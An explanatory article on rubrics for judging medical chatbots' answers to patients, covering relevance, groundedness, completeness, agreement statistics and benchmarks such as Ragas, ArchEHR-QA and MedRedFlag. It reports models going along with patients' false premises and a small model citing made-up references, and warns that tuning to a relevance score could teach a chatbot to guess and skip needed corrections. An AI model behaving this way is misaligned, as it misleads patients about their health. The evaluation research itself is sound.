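# Rubrics for judging medical language models' answers to patients: relevance, groundedness, completeness and closeness to a reference

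## Background: what a rubric compares when it scores an answer to a patient

A rubric is a written set of criteria, each with a scale, that raters use to score a piece of work, such as a student's essay. Researchers and software developers now use rubrics to score what language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, write to people who ask about their health. These patient-facing answers are free-text replies written for patients, carers or other lay readers. Most rubrics for them include some version of four criteria: relevance (whether the answer addresses the question), groundedness (whether a source such as a guideline or the patient's record supports it), completeness, and closeness to an answer that an expert wrote or approved. Many also cover how easily a lay reader could understand the answer.

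Many Americans ask chatbots about their health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, conducted in June 2026, which found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health reason. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Regular use has grown quickly. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (ABC News, 2026) cites a poll by the health policy organisation KFF in which 29% of Americans used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024. KFF found roughly the same rate across income and education groups.

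In a Gallup survey from late 2025, 14% of recent users of AI health information said it had led them to skip a visit to a healthcare provider in the past 30 days. Only 5% of the chatbot health users in the Pew survey called the information unhelpful, but this is weak evidence of quality, because someone who has to ask why a parent needed antibiotics would have difficulty telling a sound explanation from a plausible wrong one.

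### Exam scores and free-text answers

For a long time, the standard evidence that a language model knew medicine was its score on an exam such as the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The model picks one of several options for each question, and a computer checks its choices against an answer key. This method is cheap and repeatable, and it makes systems easy to compare.

A patient's question leaves the model to decide what to say, how much to say and how to word it, whereas a multiple-choice exam only requires it to recognise the right answer among the options. The exam score also covers only that choice. A model could pick "pneumonia" from a list and then, in free text, give a made-up reason for the treatment or leave out when to seek help, and its exam score would be the same.

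It is also unclear how much medical knowledge the exam measures. *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) cites evidence that models exploit quirks of the multiple-choice format and match superficial patterns, which may inflate their scores. A model could therefore score well on the exam and still answer patients poorly, so judging its answers requires reading and scoring them.

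### One question, two answers

In one example that Soni and Demner-Fushman published, someone on a public health forum asked whether the antibiotics their 88-year-old mother received in hospital after hitting her head were necessary. Researchers had paired the question with a representative record from a hospital database, not the mother's own record. The patient in that record had low oxygen, and a chest X-ray indicated that she was developing pneumonia. Staff started IV antibiotics, and she improved.

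The two answers below are constructed for illustration. Neither is the output of a real system.

**Answer A:** "Yes. A chest X-ray showed she was developing pneumonia, a lung infection, so doctors gave her IV antibiotics, and she improved."

**Answer B:** "She was given IV antibiotics to prevent infection after her head injury. This is routine. She should finish the course at home."

Both answers are short, calm and easy to read, and Answer B gives a medical reason that a worried relative might well accept. A reader who has only the question and the two answers would struggle to say which one to trust. The difference becomes obvious only when someone compares the answers with the record.

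### The four comparisons

Each of the four main criteria amounts to laying the answer beside a different text.

| Criterion | The rater compares the answer with | In the antibiotics case |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | the question | "Were they necessary?" |
| Groundedness | the source text | the hospital record |
| Completeness | what the answer should have said | the points a relative needs, such as the reason for the treatment |
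| Closeness to a reference | a reference answer, which an expert wrote or approved | a clinician's own reply to the same question |

The source text is whatever guideline, article or patient record the system was given when it answered. Many health chatbots get theirs through retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. Developers do this partly to reduce made-up claims and partly so that people can check the answer against the retrieved text. If the search returns the wrong passages, however, the answer can be faithful to them and still be useless to the patient.

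Completeness is the most loosely defined of the four criteria, because there is no list of what an answer should include unless someone writes one. Some raters compare the answer with a reference answer, some use a checklist for the particular question, and others ask whether an omission could hurt the patient.

When the rater does use a reference answer, completeness resembles closeness, but the two scores treat added content differently. Suppose Answer A also told the relative to finish the antibiotics at home. A strict completeness score would not change, because everything the answer originally contained would still be there, but a closeness score should fall because the reference contains no such advice.

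An answer can score well on one of the four comparisons and poorly on another. A reply that describes the patient's transfer between wards could be fully grounded in her record but irrelevant to her question about antibiotics. A reply could also lose marks for groundedness by adding that pneumonia is common among older hospital patients, which is true but not mentioned in her record. None of the four comparisons directly tests whether an answer is true. An answer that repeats a mistake in the source text can still count as grounded, and one that repeats a mistake in the reference can still score well on closeness.

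### Microsoft's evaluators as an example

The public documentation for Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building and testing AI applications, shows how a developer turns these comparisons into numbers. Foundry's scoring tools, called evaluators, mostly rely on a language-model judge, which is a language model that receives a rubric in its prompt and uses it to score another model's answer. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of such judges in healthcare, attributes their appeal to the cost and slowness of expert review. In one medical rubric from the review, the judge scores relevance, succinctness, medical accuracy, hallucination (invented content), completeness and coherence.

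Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators* specifies which texts each evaluator receives. The relevance evaluator gets the question and the answer. The groundedness evaluator gets the answer and the source text, and optionally the question. The response completeness evaluator gets the answer and the expected response, called the "ground truth". Each returns a score from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) with a written reason, and by default 3 or more is a pass. The Similarity evaluator, described in Microsoft's *Textual similarity evaluators*, scores closeness to a reference. It gets the question, the answer and the expected response, and uses the same scale and default pass mark.

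Microsoft explains groundedness as precision and response completeness as recall, two terms from the study of search engines. Precision is the share of a system's output that is good, and recall is the share of the good material that the system produced. If an answer makes five separately checkable claims and the source supports four, the answer's precision is 4/5. If the expected response has four points and the answer includes three, the answer's recall is 3/4.

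The analogy with precision and recall is helpful but a bit loose. A search engineer measures both against the same set of correct documents. Here, the counterpart of precision uses the source text and the counterpart of recall uses the expected response. These can differ a great deal, since a long hospital record may contain dozens of facts of which a patient's relative needs three. The evaluators also ask the judge for a grade from 1 to 5 instead of calculating a proportion of claims.

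Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)*, an earlier version of the documentation, gives an example in which a system is asked whether Marie Curie was born in Paris and replies that she was born in Warsaw. The reply matches the source text and gets 5 for groundedness and 4 for relevance. In another example, the expected response is that a shareholder meeting discussed the chief executive's pay. The system's reply mentions operational efficiency and financing instead, and gets 1 for completeness.

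The criteria overlap more in the software than in the table above. Microsoft defines its relevance score as covering the accuracy and completeness of an answer as well as its direct relevance, but the relevance evaluator never receives the source text. If a developer ran it on Answer B, the judge would receive a question and a confident reply about antibiotics, with no information about the pneumonia, and could assess accuracy only from its general medical knowledge. A good relevance score from this tool is therefore much weaker evidence of accuracy than the definition suggests.

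The default pass mark of three is also questionable, because it is the middle of the scale and lets an answer rated mediocre pass. The same default applies to a question about a shop's opening hours, which is one of the documentation's examples, and to a question about an 88-year-old's antibiotics. Developers can change the pass mark, and for groundedness they can also choose a stricter tool, Groundedness Pro, which returns only true or false and requires the source to support everything in the answer.

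### Where the medical criteria came from

Medical researchers had their own rating sheets before any of this software existed. The evaluation of Med-PaLM, a language model that Google adapted to medical questions, set the pattern in 2022. Its developers had clinicians rate long-form answers on several axes, including agreement with scientific consensus, incorrect content, missing content, possible harm and bias, and they rated a successor model in a similar way in 2023. Genovese and colleagues describe a later study of patient-facing answers by Diekmann and colleagues, whose eight criteria include nearly all of these, some under the same names, and add empathy and grammar.

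Also in 2023, Ayers and colleagues compared physicians' and a chatbot's replies to the same questions from a public social media forum. Raters judged each reply on the quality of its information and on its empathy, or bedside manner. They had no hospital notes for the people who had posted, so they could not have checked the replies against a record or scored groundedness as the table defines it.

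More studies followed, and each tended to use its own scoring sheet. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies and sorted what the raters had judged into 17 dimensions. They grouped these under five principles, whose initials spell the framework's name, QUEST. "Quality of information" includes accuracy, relevance and comprehensiveness. "Understanding and reasoning" concerns whether the model interprets the query correctly and applies logic to it, and "expression style and persona" covers clarity and empathy. "Safety and harm" includes bias and fabrication, and "trust and confidence" includes the user's satisfaction. They adapted most of the definitions from the Merriam-Webster dictionary, which suggests that there was little agreed technical vocabulary to use.

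In QUEST, a relevant response addresses the user's query without unnecessary or unrelated information. A comprehensive response covers all the critical aspects of the query, which the reviewed studies also called completeness or exhaustiveness. Tam and colleagues list similarity to an expert's response as a concept related to trust. None of their 17 dimensions covers groundedness, meaning support by a given source text. The nearest is "fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism", which belongs to safety and harm. Groundedness is probably missing partly because many early studies typed questions into ChatGPT, which answered from what it had learned in training, so there was no source text to compare with.

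Overlapping criteria can distort a total score. Tam and colleagues count the omission of critical details as one form of falsification, so a rater who follows the definitions closely could mark down the same gap twice, once for comprehensiveness and once for safety. A rubric shared across questions also has to be general enough to fit all of them. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) instead uses criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation.

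### Measuring agreement

A score is useful only if a second competent rater would have given about the same one. The simplest check is percentage agreement, the share of answers to which two raters gave the same label. This measure is easy to understand, but it can be inflated. If nearly every answer is acceptable, two raters can agree nearly all the time by ticking "acceptable" without reading.

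Kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement that the raters achieved, subtracts the agreement to expect by chance, and divides by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can be much lower than raw agreement. Soni and Demner-Fushman had three medical students judge whether each answer used the evidence in the patient's record, and pairs of students agreed 76.5% of the time on average. But 82.6% of their labels were "yes", 10.0% were "no" and 7.3% were "refutes", meaning that the record contradicted something in the answer. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree with probability 0.826² + 0.100² + 0.073², or about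 0.698. Kappa is then (0.765 − 0.698) ÷ (1 − 0.698), or about 0.22. If the three labels had been equally common, chance agreement would have been one third and the same 76.5% would have given a kappa of about 0.65.

A low kappa can come from careless raters or a vague criterion, or mostly from one label being much more common than the others. Soni and Demner-Fushman therefore report both kappa and percent agreement, and it is sensible to distrust a study that gives only one. In medicine the rare label is often the one that matters, and 76.5% agreement is weak evidence that raters can spot the few answers that contradict the record.

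AUC, short for "area under the curve", suits cases where a judge produces a graded score and clinicians have already sorted the answers into two classes, such as safe and harmful. It is the probability that a randomly chosen safe answer scores higher than a randomly chosen harmful one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three safe answers score 3, 5 and 5, and two harmful ones score 2 and 4. The safe answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Scoring at random would give 0.5 on average.

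AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A judge that gave every safe answer a 5 and every harmful answer a 4 would have a perfect AUC of 1.0, but with a pass mark of 3, it would pass every harmful answer.

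## Relevance: does the answer address the patient's question?

Relevance is the easiest of the four criteria to score because a rater needs only the question and the answer. Developers score it in two main ways. A person or a language model reads both texts and gives a grade, or software generates questions that the answer would suit and measures how similar they are to the patient's question.

### Rating relevance directly

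Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-Eval*, define a relevant answer as one that addresses the specific medical question the patient asked. Six physicians used a five-point scale, from "disagree" to "agree", to rate answers to 100 questions from users of a health app. The physicians agreed with each other much less about relevance when they rated single sentences, probably because a sentence of background can look pointless on its own even when it is useful within the full answer.

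The medical students who rated the antibiotics case for Soni and Demner-Fushman chose among three grades. They gave "yes" to full, direct and explicit answers, "partially" to answers that were incomplete or only implied, and "no" to the rest. Across 2,800 answers from 28 systems, they chose "yes" 45.5% of the time, "partially" 31.4% and "no" 23.1%. Answers usually got a low grade because the system had reworded the hospital record without addressing the question.

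Answer A, which begins with "Yes" and gives the reason, gets a "yes" on this scale. Answer B is harder to grade. The relative asked whether the antibiotics were necessary, and B only implies that they were, so a strict rater would choose "partially". But the dataset also contains a clinician's rewording of the question, "Why was she given antibiotics during her hospital stay?" B answers that version fully, directly and explicitly, and would get a "yes". B's explanation is wrong, since the antibiotics treated pneumonia, but relevance does not depend on correctness.

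Something similar happened with a real system, which replied that the antibiotics were a precaution against infection after the head injury. Soni and Demner-Fushman published three sample replies for this case, and this one did worst on use of the record and on medical knowledge. A different reply, essentially that there was no information about whether the antibiotics were necessary, did worst at answering the question.

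### Working backwards from the answer

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, introduced the other method as part of a toolkit for evaluating RAG systems. They reasoned that if an answer addresses a question, it should be possible to guess the question from the answer alone. The calculation has three steps:

1. A language model reads the answer and writes *n* questions that it could be answering. The default is three, according to Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, the toolkit's documentation.
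2. A second model converts each of these questions, and the patient's real question, into an embedding. This is a long list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Software calculates the cosine similarity between the real question and each generated one, and takes the average.

If *q* is the embedding of the real question and *q₁* to *qₙ* are those of the generated questions, then:

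answer relevance = [cos(*q*, *q₁*) + … + cos(*q*, *qₙ*)] ÷ *n*

The software computes the cosine of two lists by multiplying their corresponding entries, adding up the results and dividing by the product of the lists' vector lengths. If embeddings had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a cosine of (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. The maximum is 1, for lists that point in the same direction. Negative values are possible but unusual.

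A model might generate three questions from Answer A: "Did she need antibiotics?", "Why did doctors give her antibiotics?" and "What did her chest X-ray show?" Suppose their similarities to the relative's message are 0.92, 0.88 and 0.66. Answer A's score is the average, 2.46 ÷ 3, or 0.82. The model might generate these questions from Answer B: "Why did she get antibiotics after her head injury?", "Are antibiotics routine after a head injury?" and "Should she finish the antibiotics at home?" If their similarities are 0.93, 0.85 and 0.74, Answer B scores 0.84, slightly higher than Answer A.

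These similarities are invented, but B could plausibly score higher because the relative's message mentions the head injury and B repeats it. The calculation includes the pneumonia only if the relative mentioned it. Es and colleagues state that their measure does not take factuality into account.

Individual scores are also hard to interpret. In an example from the Ragas documentation, someone asks when the first Super Bowl was and gets the date. The answer scores 0.917, although it seems fully relevant. A wrong date would presumably score about the same. *ragR* (2026), a version of the method for the programming language R, maps the scores onto a three-point scale to compare them with human ratings, which requires choosing cut-offs.

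Es and colleagues tested the method on 50 questions about Wikipedia pages. ChatGPT wrote an ordinary answer and a deliberately incomplete one to each question, and human annotators picked the more relevant of the two. The answer they picked had the higher Ragas score 78% of the time. When ChatGPT instead graded each answer directly from 0 to 10, its grades agreed with the annotators' choices 52% of the time, which is about the rate expected by chance.

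This test is narrow because it compared complete answers with incomplete ones, used no questions from patients, and relied on a 2023 model for the direct grading. *ARES* (2023) reports that judge models trained to classify relevance directly were more accurate than Ragas by 14.4 percentage points on average. Direct grading can therefore be more accurate than the question-guessing method when the judge is good enough, and judges have improved a great deal since 2023.

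### One word, several scores

The Ragas score is meant to fall when an answer is incomplete or contains redundant material, so it partly measures completeness. In another example from the documentation, the question is where France is and what its capital is. The answer "France is in western Europe" is on topic but counts as low-relevance because it leaves out the capital. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes the score as favouring answers that address the question "directly and completely".

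Accuracy also counts towards Microsoft's relevance score, and the judge's written explanation for giving the Marie Curie reply a 4 includes that the reply is correct. Conversely, relevance counts towards the "answer accuracy" score described in Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics*. The lowest grade, zero, covers both inaccurate answers and answers to a different question, so a developer cannot tell from a zero which problem to fix.

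The largest departure comes from ArchEHR-QA, a shared task in which research teams ran their systems on the same patient cases, including the antibiotics one. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs*, define its "relevance" as the average of six measures of similarity between the system's answer and a clinician's. That is closeness to a reference under another name. (The task's other main score concerns the answer's citations.)

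| Score called "relevance" | What it compares | Does a false statement lower it? | Does an omission lower it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bologna and colleagues | answer and question | No, correctness has its own rating | Only if part of the question goes unanswered |
| Ragas | questions guessed from the answer, and the real question | Not by design | Yes, by design |
| Microsoft | answer and question | Yes, if the judge notices | Yes, if the judge notices |
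| Soni and Demner-Fushman, for ArchEHR-QA | answer and a clinician's answer | Only if it makes the two texts less similar | Only if it makes the two texts less similar |

Comparing these numbers across studies can lead to false conclusions. The medical students judged that 76.9% of the answers from the 28 systems in the shared task addressed the question at least partly, but the same systems' "relevance" scores were between 15.4% and 35.9%. These low percentages probably reflect how differently two people can word a 75-word answer. A reader used to Ragas scores of around 0.9 might wrongly take them to mean that even the best system missed the question about two times in three.

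Two studies that use different relevance scores could also disagree about whether a change to a chatbot helped. Correcting Answer B's explanation should raise Microsoft's score if the judge can detect the error, but it might not change the Ragas score.

Even within ArchEHR-QA, the "relevance" score depends on which reference is used. Because clinicians' answers are expensive, Soni and Demner-Fushman also tried a stand-in made of the question and the key sentences from the hospital record. They then ranked the systems by each automatic score and compared the rankings with the students' judgements of whether the answers addressed the question. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For BERTScore, one of the similarity measures, tau was 0.56 with the clinicians' answers as the reference and negative with the stand-in.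 With the stand-in, a simple baseline that copied sentences from the record got the highest "relevance" score of all, as expected when the reference is mostly text from the record.

### Long messages and several questions

Patients rarely send a single, clear question. In the ArchEHR-QA dataset, their messages average 91 words, which clinicians shortened to about 10. The choice of version affects any relevance score, as Answer B's two possible grades showed. It probably affects the Ragas method more. Given the full message, Ragas would compare short generated questions with a long text about the mother's age, heart, blood count and breathing, so even an excellent answer could get a fairly low score.

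A message may also contain several questions of unequal importance. Suppose a patient asks whether to stop a blood thinner before having a tooth out, and which mouthwash to use afterwards. A reply that addresses only one of these questions is rated "partially", whichever one it is. The Ragas average does not weight by importance either. Scoring each question separately would show which one the reply addressed, though someone must first decide what the questions are.

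### False premises

Sometimes the best reply does not answer the question. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who finds a small bump under their armpit and asks for the best treatments for lymphoma. A list of cancer treatments would be highly relevant to that question, but a doctor would more likely explain that lymphoma is rare and that the bump may well be a harmless skin irritation.

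To find real cases, Sambara and colleagues took 33,090 exchanges from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer medical questions. GPT-5 summarised the question each patient asked and, separately, the question the clinician seemed to be answering. The researchers kept exchanges where the two differed substantially, which left 1,103 after filtering. A physician who checked samples found 7 mistakes among 300 flagged exchanges and 1 missed case among 60 unflagged ones.

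Ragas and *MedRedFlag* use almost the same procedure but interpret the result in opposite ways. Both infer a question from the answer and compare it with the one the patient asked. Ragas counts a mismatch as poor relevance, while *MedRedFlag* uses it to identify replies in which a doctor steers a patient away from a mistake. A chatbot tuned to raise its Ragas score could therefore learn to avoid such replies.

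Sambara and colleagues instead score whether the answer addresses a false assumption and whether it still "accommodates" the assumption by giving the patient what they asked for. On 100 of the questions, GPT-5 addressed a false assumption in 88% of cases and accommodated one in 73%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 78% and 60%. Both models now have successors. Detecting the false assumptions was evidently not the main difficulty, because when the researchers gave GPT-5 a list of them, it addressed them every time but still accommodated them in 60% of cases.

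A high general rating can hide the same problem. In *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), three cancer specialists rated answers to 25 real patient questions, and GPT-4-Turbo averaged 4.13 out of 5. But when given 585 questions written to contain false premises, it fully corrected the premises in only 15.4%. One question comes from the child of a woman with advanced lymphoma. The woman's companions have told her that she will get no treatment, and the child asks what to expect. A reply about palliative care would address the question but leave a dangerous mistake uncorrected, since some advanced lymphomas are curable. In a later version of *Cancer-Myth*, the best rate among the models tested, which included GPT-5, was 43%. The researchers selected questions that earlier models had failed, so these rates are a poor guide to how often chatbots miss false premises in ordinary use.

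A rubric that rewards only corrections of false premises would favour a chatbot that also rejects true ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that methods which catch more false premises also tend to reject more true ones. When Gemini 3 Flash checked premises from *Cancer-Myth* without outside documents, it correctly judged 93 of 100 false premises but only 38 of 116 true ones.

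Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found a false premise in about 13%. They used this share to weight scores from 1 to 5 on the two types of question:

overall score = 0.13 × score on false-premise questions + 0.87 × score on ordinary questions

A chatbot that scores 5 on false premises and 3 on ordinary questions gets 3.26 overall, while one that scores 2 and 5 gets 4.61. By this measure, simply answering the question beat every specialised method. This conclusion is less secure for medicine because the 13% weight on false premises comes from general conversations, and patients may be mistaken more often. *What Patients Really Ask* (Xiong, Jia and Wong, 2026) reports incorrect assumptions in a considerable portion of its questions. The formula also penalises needlessly doubting a patient as much as letting a dangerous belief stand, although the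 two are not equally bad.

### Missing context and urgent care

The right answer to "What should I take for a headache?" may change if the patient is pregnant. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) uses "patient-context ambiguity" for clear questions whose answer depends on something the patient has not disclosed. Patients often do not know which details matter. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, describes a patient who asked how to reduce a lab value and only later mentioned that a clinician had said the value was genetic and not actionable.

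The right reply may then be a clarifying question. In a small study reported in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 8 of 10 participants preferred a chatbot that asked clarifying questions for four turns over one that answered immediately. Relevance scores can penalise such questions. "Are you pregnant?" does not answer the headache question directly or indirectly, so it gets a "no" on the three-grade scale. AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, which reproduces the Ragas method, checks for noncommittal answers and sets the score to 0 if every generated question comes with a flag marking the answer as noncommittal. This penalty is sensible for a chatbot that keeps replying "I don't know", but a necessary clarifying question could also score 0. Developers who optimise for such a score may unintentionally train a chatbot to guess instead of asking.

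Urgent cases have a similar problem. Sambara and colleagues describe a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin, has a red toe after stubbing it, and asks how best to remove a splinter. She needs immediate in-person care because infections in diabetic feet can progress quickly. The answer "Go to the emergency department now" doesn't address her question about the splinter, so a literal-minded rater could mark it down. GPT-5's answer warned her about infection and then gave instructions for dealing with the splinter. Those instructions would probably raise its relevance score.

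For this case, the physicians wrote a separate yes-or-no test of whether the answer describes splinter removal. A "yes" counts against the answer, even if it also recommends emergency care.

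## Groundedness: are the answer's claims supported by its source?

Answer B did well on relevance, but its groundedness depends on the hospital record. Ragas calls groundedness "faithfulness", and ArchEHR-QA calls its version "factuality", although it doesn't directly measure truth.

### Splitting the answer and checking each claim

The usual method, which Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, call decompose-then-verify, has four steps:

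1. A language model splits the answer into claims, which are single statements that someone can check on their own.
2. Software finds the passages of the source text that bear on each claim. If the source is short, the checker can simply read all of it.
3. A person or a language model labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned.
4. Software divides the number of supported claims by the number of all claims.

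Here is how the two answers about antibiotics might come out:

| Answer | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | A chest X-ray showed she was developing pneumonia | Supported |
| A | Doctors gave her IV antibiotics for it | Supported |
| A | She improved | Supported |
| B | She received IV antibiotics | Supported |
| B | Their purpose was to prevent infection after her head injury | Contradicted |
| B | This is routine | Not mentioned |
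| B | She should finish the course at home | Not mentioned |

Answer A scores 3/3, or 1, and Answer B scores 1/4, or 0.25. The score depends on where the model splits the text into claims. If it kept B's first sentence whole, that sentence would be a single contradicted claim and B would score 0/3.

The division also treats a claim that the record contradicts the same as one that it doesn't mention, although a false reason for treatment is usually worse than an unsupported remark that the treatment is routine. K-QA, a set of real patients' questions with physicians' answers, has a separate "hallucination rate" that counts only contradictions.

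The table leaves out Answer A's first word, "Yes", which asserts that the antibiotics were necessary. The reader has to infer this from the record. A scores 4/4 if the checker accepts reasonable inferences and 3/4 if the source has to state every claim explicitly. Jonker, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, tried a prompt that told the model not to "infer, generalize, explain, justify, speculate". A system that followed it would probably leave out the "Yes", the part that answers the relative's question.

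Answer A's explanation that pneumonia is "a lung infection" raises a similar problem. Hospital staff have no reason to define pneumonia in their notes, so a strict checker could count the definition as an unsupported claim. A rubric for patient-facing answers should probably exempt definitions and other common knowledge, because otherwise answers would lose marks for explanations that lay readers need.

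### Why medical advice is hard to split

FActScore, the 2023 tool that popularised this method, used biographies as its test material. A sentence such as "Michael Collins was a pilot" is already a claim. Advice to patients is full of conditions, hedges and instructions addressed to "you", and Huang and colleagues list seven ways in which splitting it can go wrong:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Example |
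|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable | The claim is about the conversation or the patient's experience, which no reference text covers | "I spoke with your doctor" |
| Hallucinated | The splitter adds something that the answer did not state | "If the tests are rare" becomes "The tests are rare" |
| Incomplete | The claim loses a condition or qualifier | "They may recommend that you see a specialist", without the "if" |
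| Wrongly structured | The claim is still an instruction | "Take ibuprofen for your pain" |
| Context-dependent | The claim makes no sense on its own | "Ice is good for this situation" |
| Redundant | The same information counts more than once | "She had a fever" and "She had a high temperature" |
| Omitted | Something important never becomes a claim | A warning that the splitter skips |

If the splitter drops a condition from a claim, the score can come out too low or too high. Suppose an answer tells a patient to call a doctor if the pain gets worse. The splitter might reduce this to "You should call a doctor", and the checker might then reject it because the guideline recommends calling only in some cases. But if the answer gets the condition wrong, dropping it removes the mistake before the check.

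Huang and colleagues propose MedScore, which gives the splitting model instructions for avoiding these faults, eight worked examples and the text around each sentence. They compared it with FActScore and with VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), which extracts only claims it classes as verifiable. They tested the methods on 300 replies by doctors on Reddit, which a language model had expanded with explanations and sympathetic remarks.

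| | FActScore | MedScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average claims per answer | 28.6 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Answers with no claims at all | 0% | 0% | 14.7% |
| Valid claims in a hand-checked sample | 14 of 75 | 28 of 39 | 9 of 10 |

Most of FActScore's claims were faulty. Nearly all of VeriScore's were valid, but it found so few that much of each answer would go unchecked. MedScore seems the best compromise, although the hand-checked sample covers only three answers, and Huang and colleagues judged the claims by the same list of faults that they had designed MedScore to avoid. The differences in the number of claims are more reliable because they come from all 300 answers. A second set contained shorter answers by ordinary users of Yahoo! Answers. VeriScore found no claims in 53.7% of these, and MedScore found none in 10.1%.

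An unsupported claim lowers the score more when the answer has fewer claims. It lowers the score by 25 percentage points if the answer has four claims, and by about 3 if it has 29.

The choice of source matters too. Huang and colleagues checked claims against the doctor's original reply, a library of medical texts, and a language model's own knowledge. Checking against a model's own knowledge doesn't measure groundedness, because there is no source text. They removed Wikipedia from the library because searches occasionally returned the plots of medical films and TV shows. In the 2026 version of *MedScore*, they report that the final score varies substantially with the splitting method, the reference texts and the underlying model. Song and colleagues also found that a model's score on one kind of writing does not necessarily correlate with its score on another. A groundedness score of 0.9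 is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports how they obtained it.

### Checking citations instead of claims

ArchEHR-QA avoids the splitting problem by making systems cite numbered sentences from the patient's record. Software then compares the citations with an answer key. To make the key, Soni, Demner-Fushman and licensed clinicians labelled every sentence in the record excerpts as essential, supplementary or not relevant. The excerpts in their 134 cases average about 26 sentences, with 6.6 essential and 5.2 supplementary.

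Precision is then the share of cited sentences that the key counts as correct, and recall is the share of correct sentences that the answer cites. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the strict version, only essential sentences count as correct. In the lenient version, supplementary sentences count as well.

One case in the dataset concerns a 59-year-old man with an aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery. His child asks why surgeons operated. Sentences 1 and 2 of the record are essential and describe an emergency repair after the aneurysm ruptured. Sentence 3 is supplementary and mentions two cardiac arrests during the operation. A sample answer from a language model cites all three. Its strict precision is 2/3 and its recall is 2/2, so its strict F1 is 0.8, while its lenient F1 is 1.

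But the answer ends with the claim that surgeons operated to save the man's life after he had two cardiac arrests during the operation, which reverses the order of events. The citation score doesn't reflect this error because it depends only on which sentences the system cited. Answer B could also score well if it cited the chest X-ray sentence after its false explanation.

The lenient version can give a lower score than the strict one, because it lowers recall when an answer leaves out supplementary sentences. In a case about a blocked bile duct, the clinician's answer cites all four essential sentences and neither of the two supplementary ones. Its F1 is 1 under the strict version and 0.8 under the lenient one.

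The key is partly a matter of opinion. Clinicians who reviewed the first set of labels kept 77.1% of them, and a second reviewer kept 84.7% of the revised set. The most common change in both rounds was from essential to supplementary.

These changes greatly affected the rankings in the 2025 shared task. Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering*, scored 24 teams with both the preliminary and final keys. The team with the best strict F1 on the preliminary key, 60.5%, fell to twelfth on the final key, with 50.1%. The winner on the final key, with 58.8%, had been sixth on the preliminary one. Its recall was 72.0%, but its precision was only 49.6%, so about half of the sentences it cited were not essential.

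The 2026 edition has 167 cases and divides the work into four subtasks, according to *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026). In one, systems only pick the smallest set of record sentences that supports an answer. Jonker and colleagues report that the best strict F1 on this subtask was 63.7% and the median was 59.8%. The best score was a little higher than in 2025, but the two are only roughly comparable because the test cases differ and systems no longer had to write an answer at the same time.

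In another subtask, systems match each sentence of an existing answer to the record sentences that support it. This comes closer to measuring groundedness, since each citation is tied to a particular statement. However, clinicians wrote the answers, so a system with a high score may still make ungrounded statements in its own answers.

### When the search returns the wrong text

Systems in ArchEHR-QA receive a record excerpt that people have already matched to the question, but a chatbot that uses retrieval-augmented generation has to search for its source text. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) examined each stage of this process in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. They took 100 patients' questions from K-QA and 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered every question with and without retrieval. With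 retrieval, the models received the 16 top-ranked passages from a search of PubMed, clinical guidelines, textbooks, Wikipedia and a medical education library.

Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgements about the passages, citations and answers. Each question had a list of must-have statements, the points a correct answer needs. The experts counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported one of these statements.

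The search performed poorly. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passage among their 16. The results were somewhat better for patients' questions, where 28% of the passages were relevant and 25% of the questions had none.

The models also often cited irrelevant passages and missed relevant ones. Of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited, 41% were relevant, and it cited 49% of the relevant passages available. For Llama, these figures were 43% and 27.5%. More than a third of Llama's references did not come from the retrieved passages, and when the researchers looked for these online, they could not confirm 77.2% of them. Many had made-up titles or authors.

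Retrieval made the answers slightly worse on average:

| Change with retrieval, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without any factual error | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Statements that were true | −1.6 | −1.9 |
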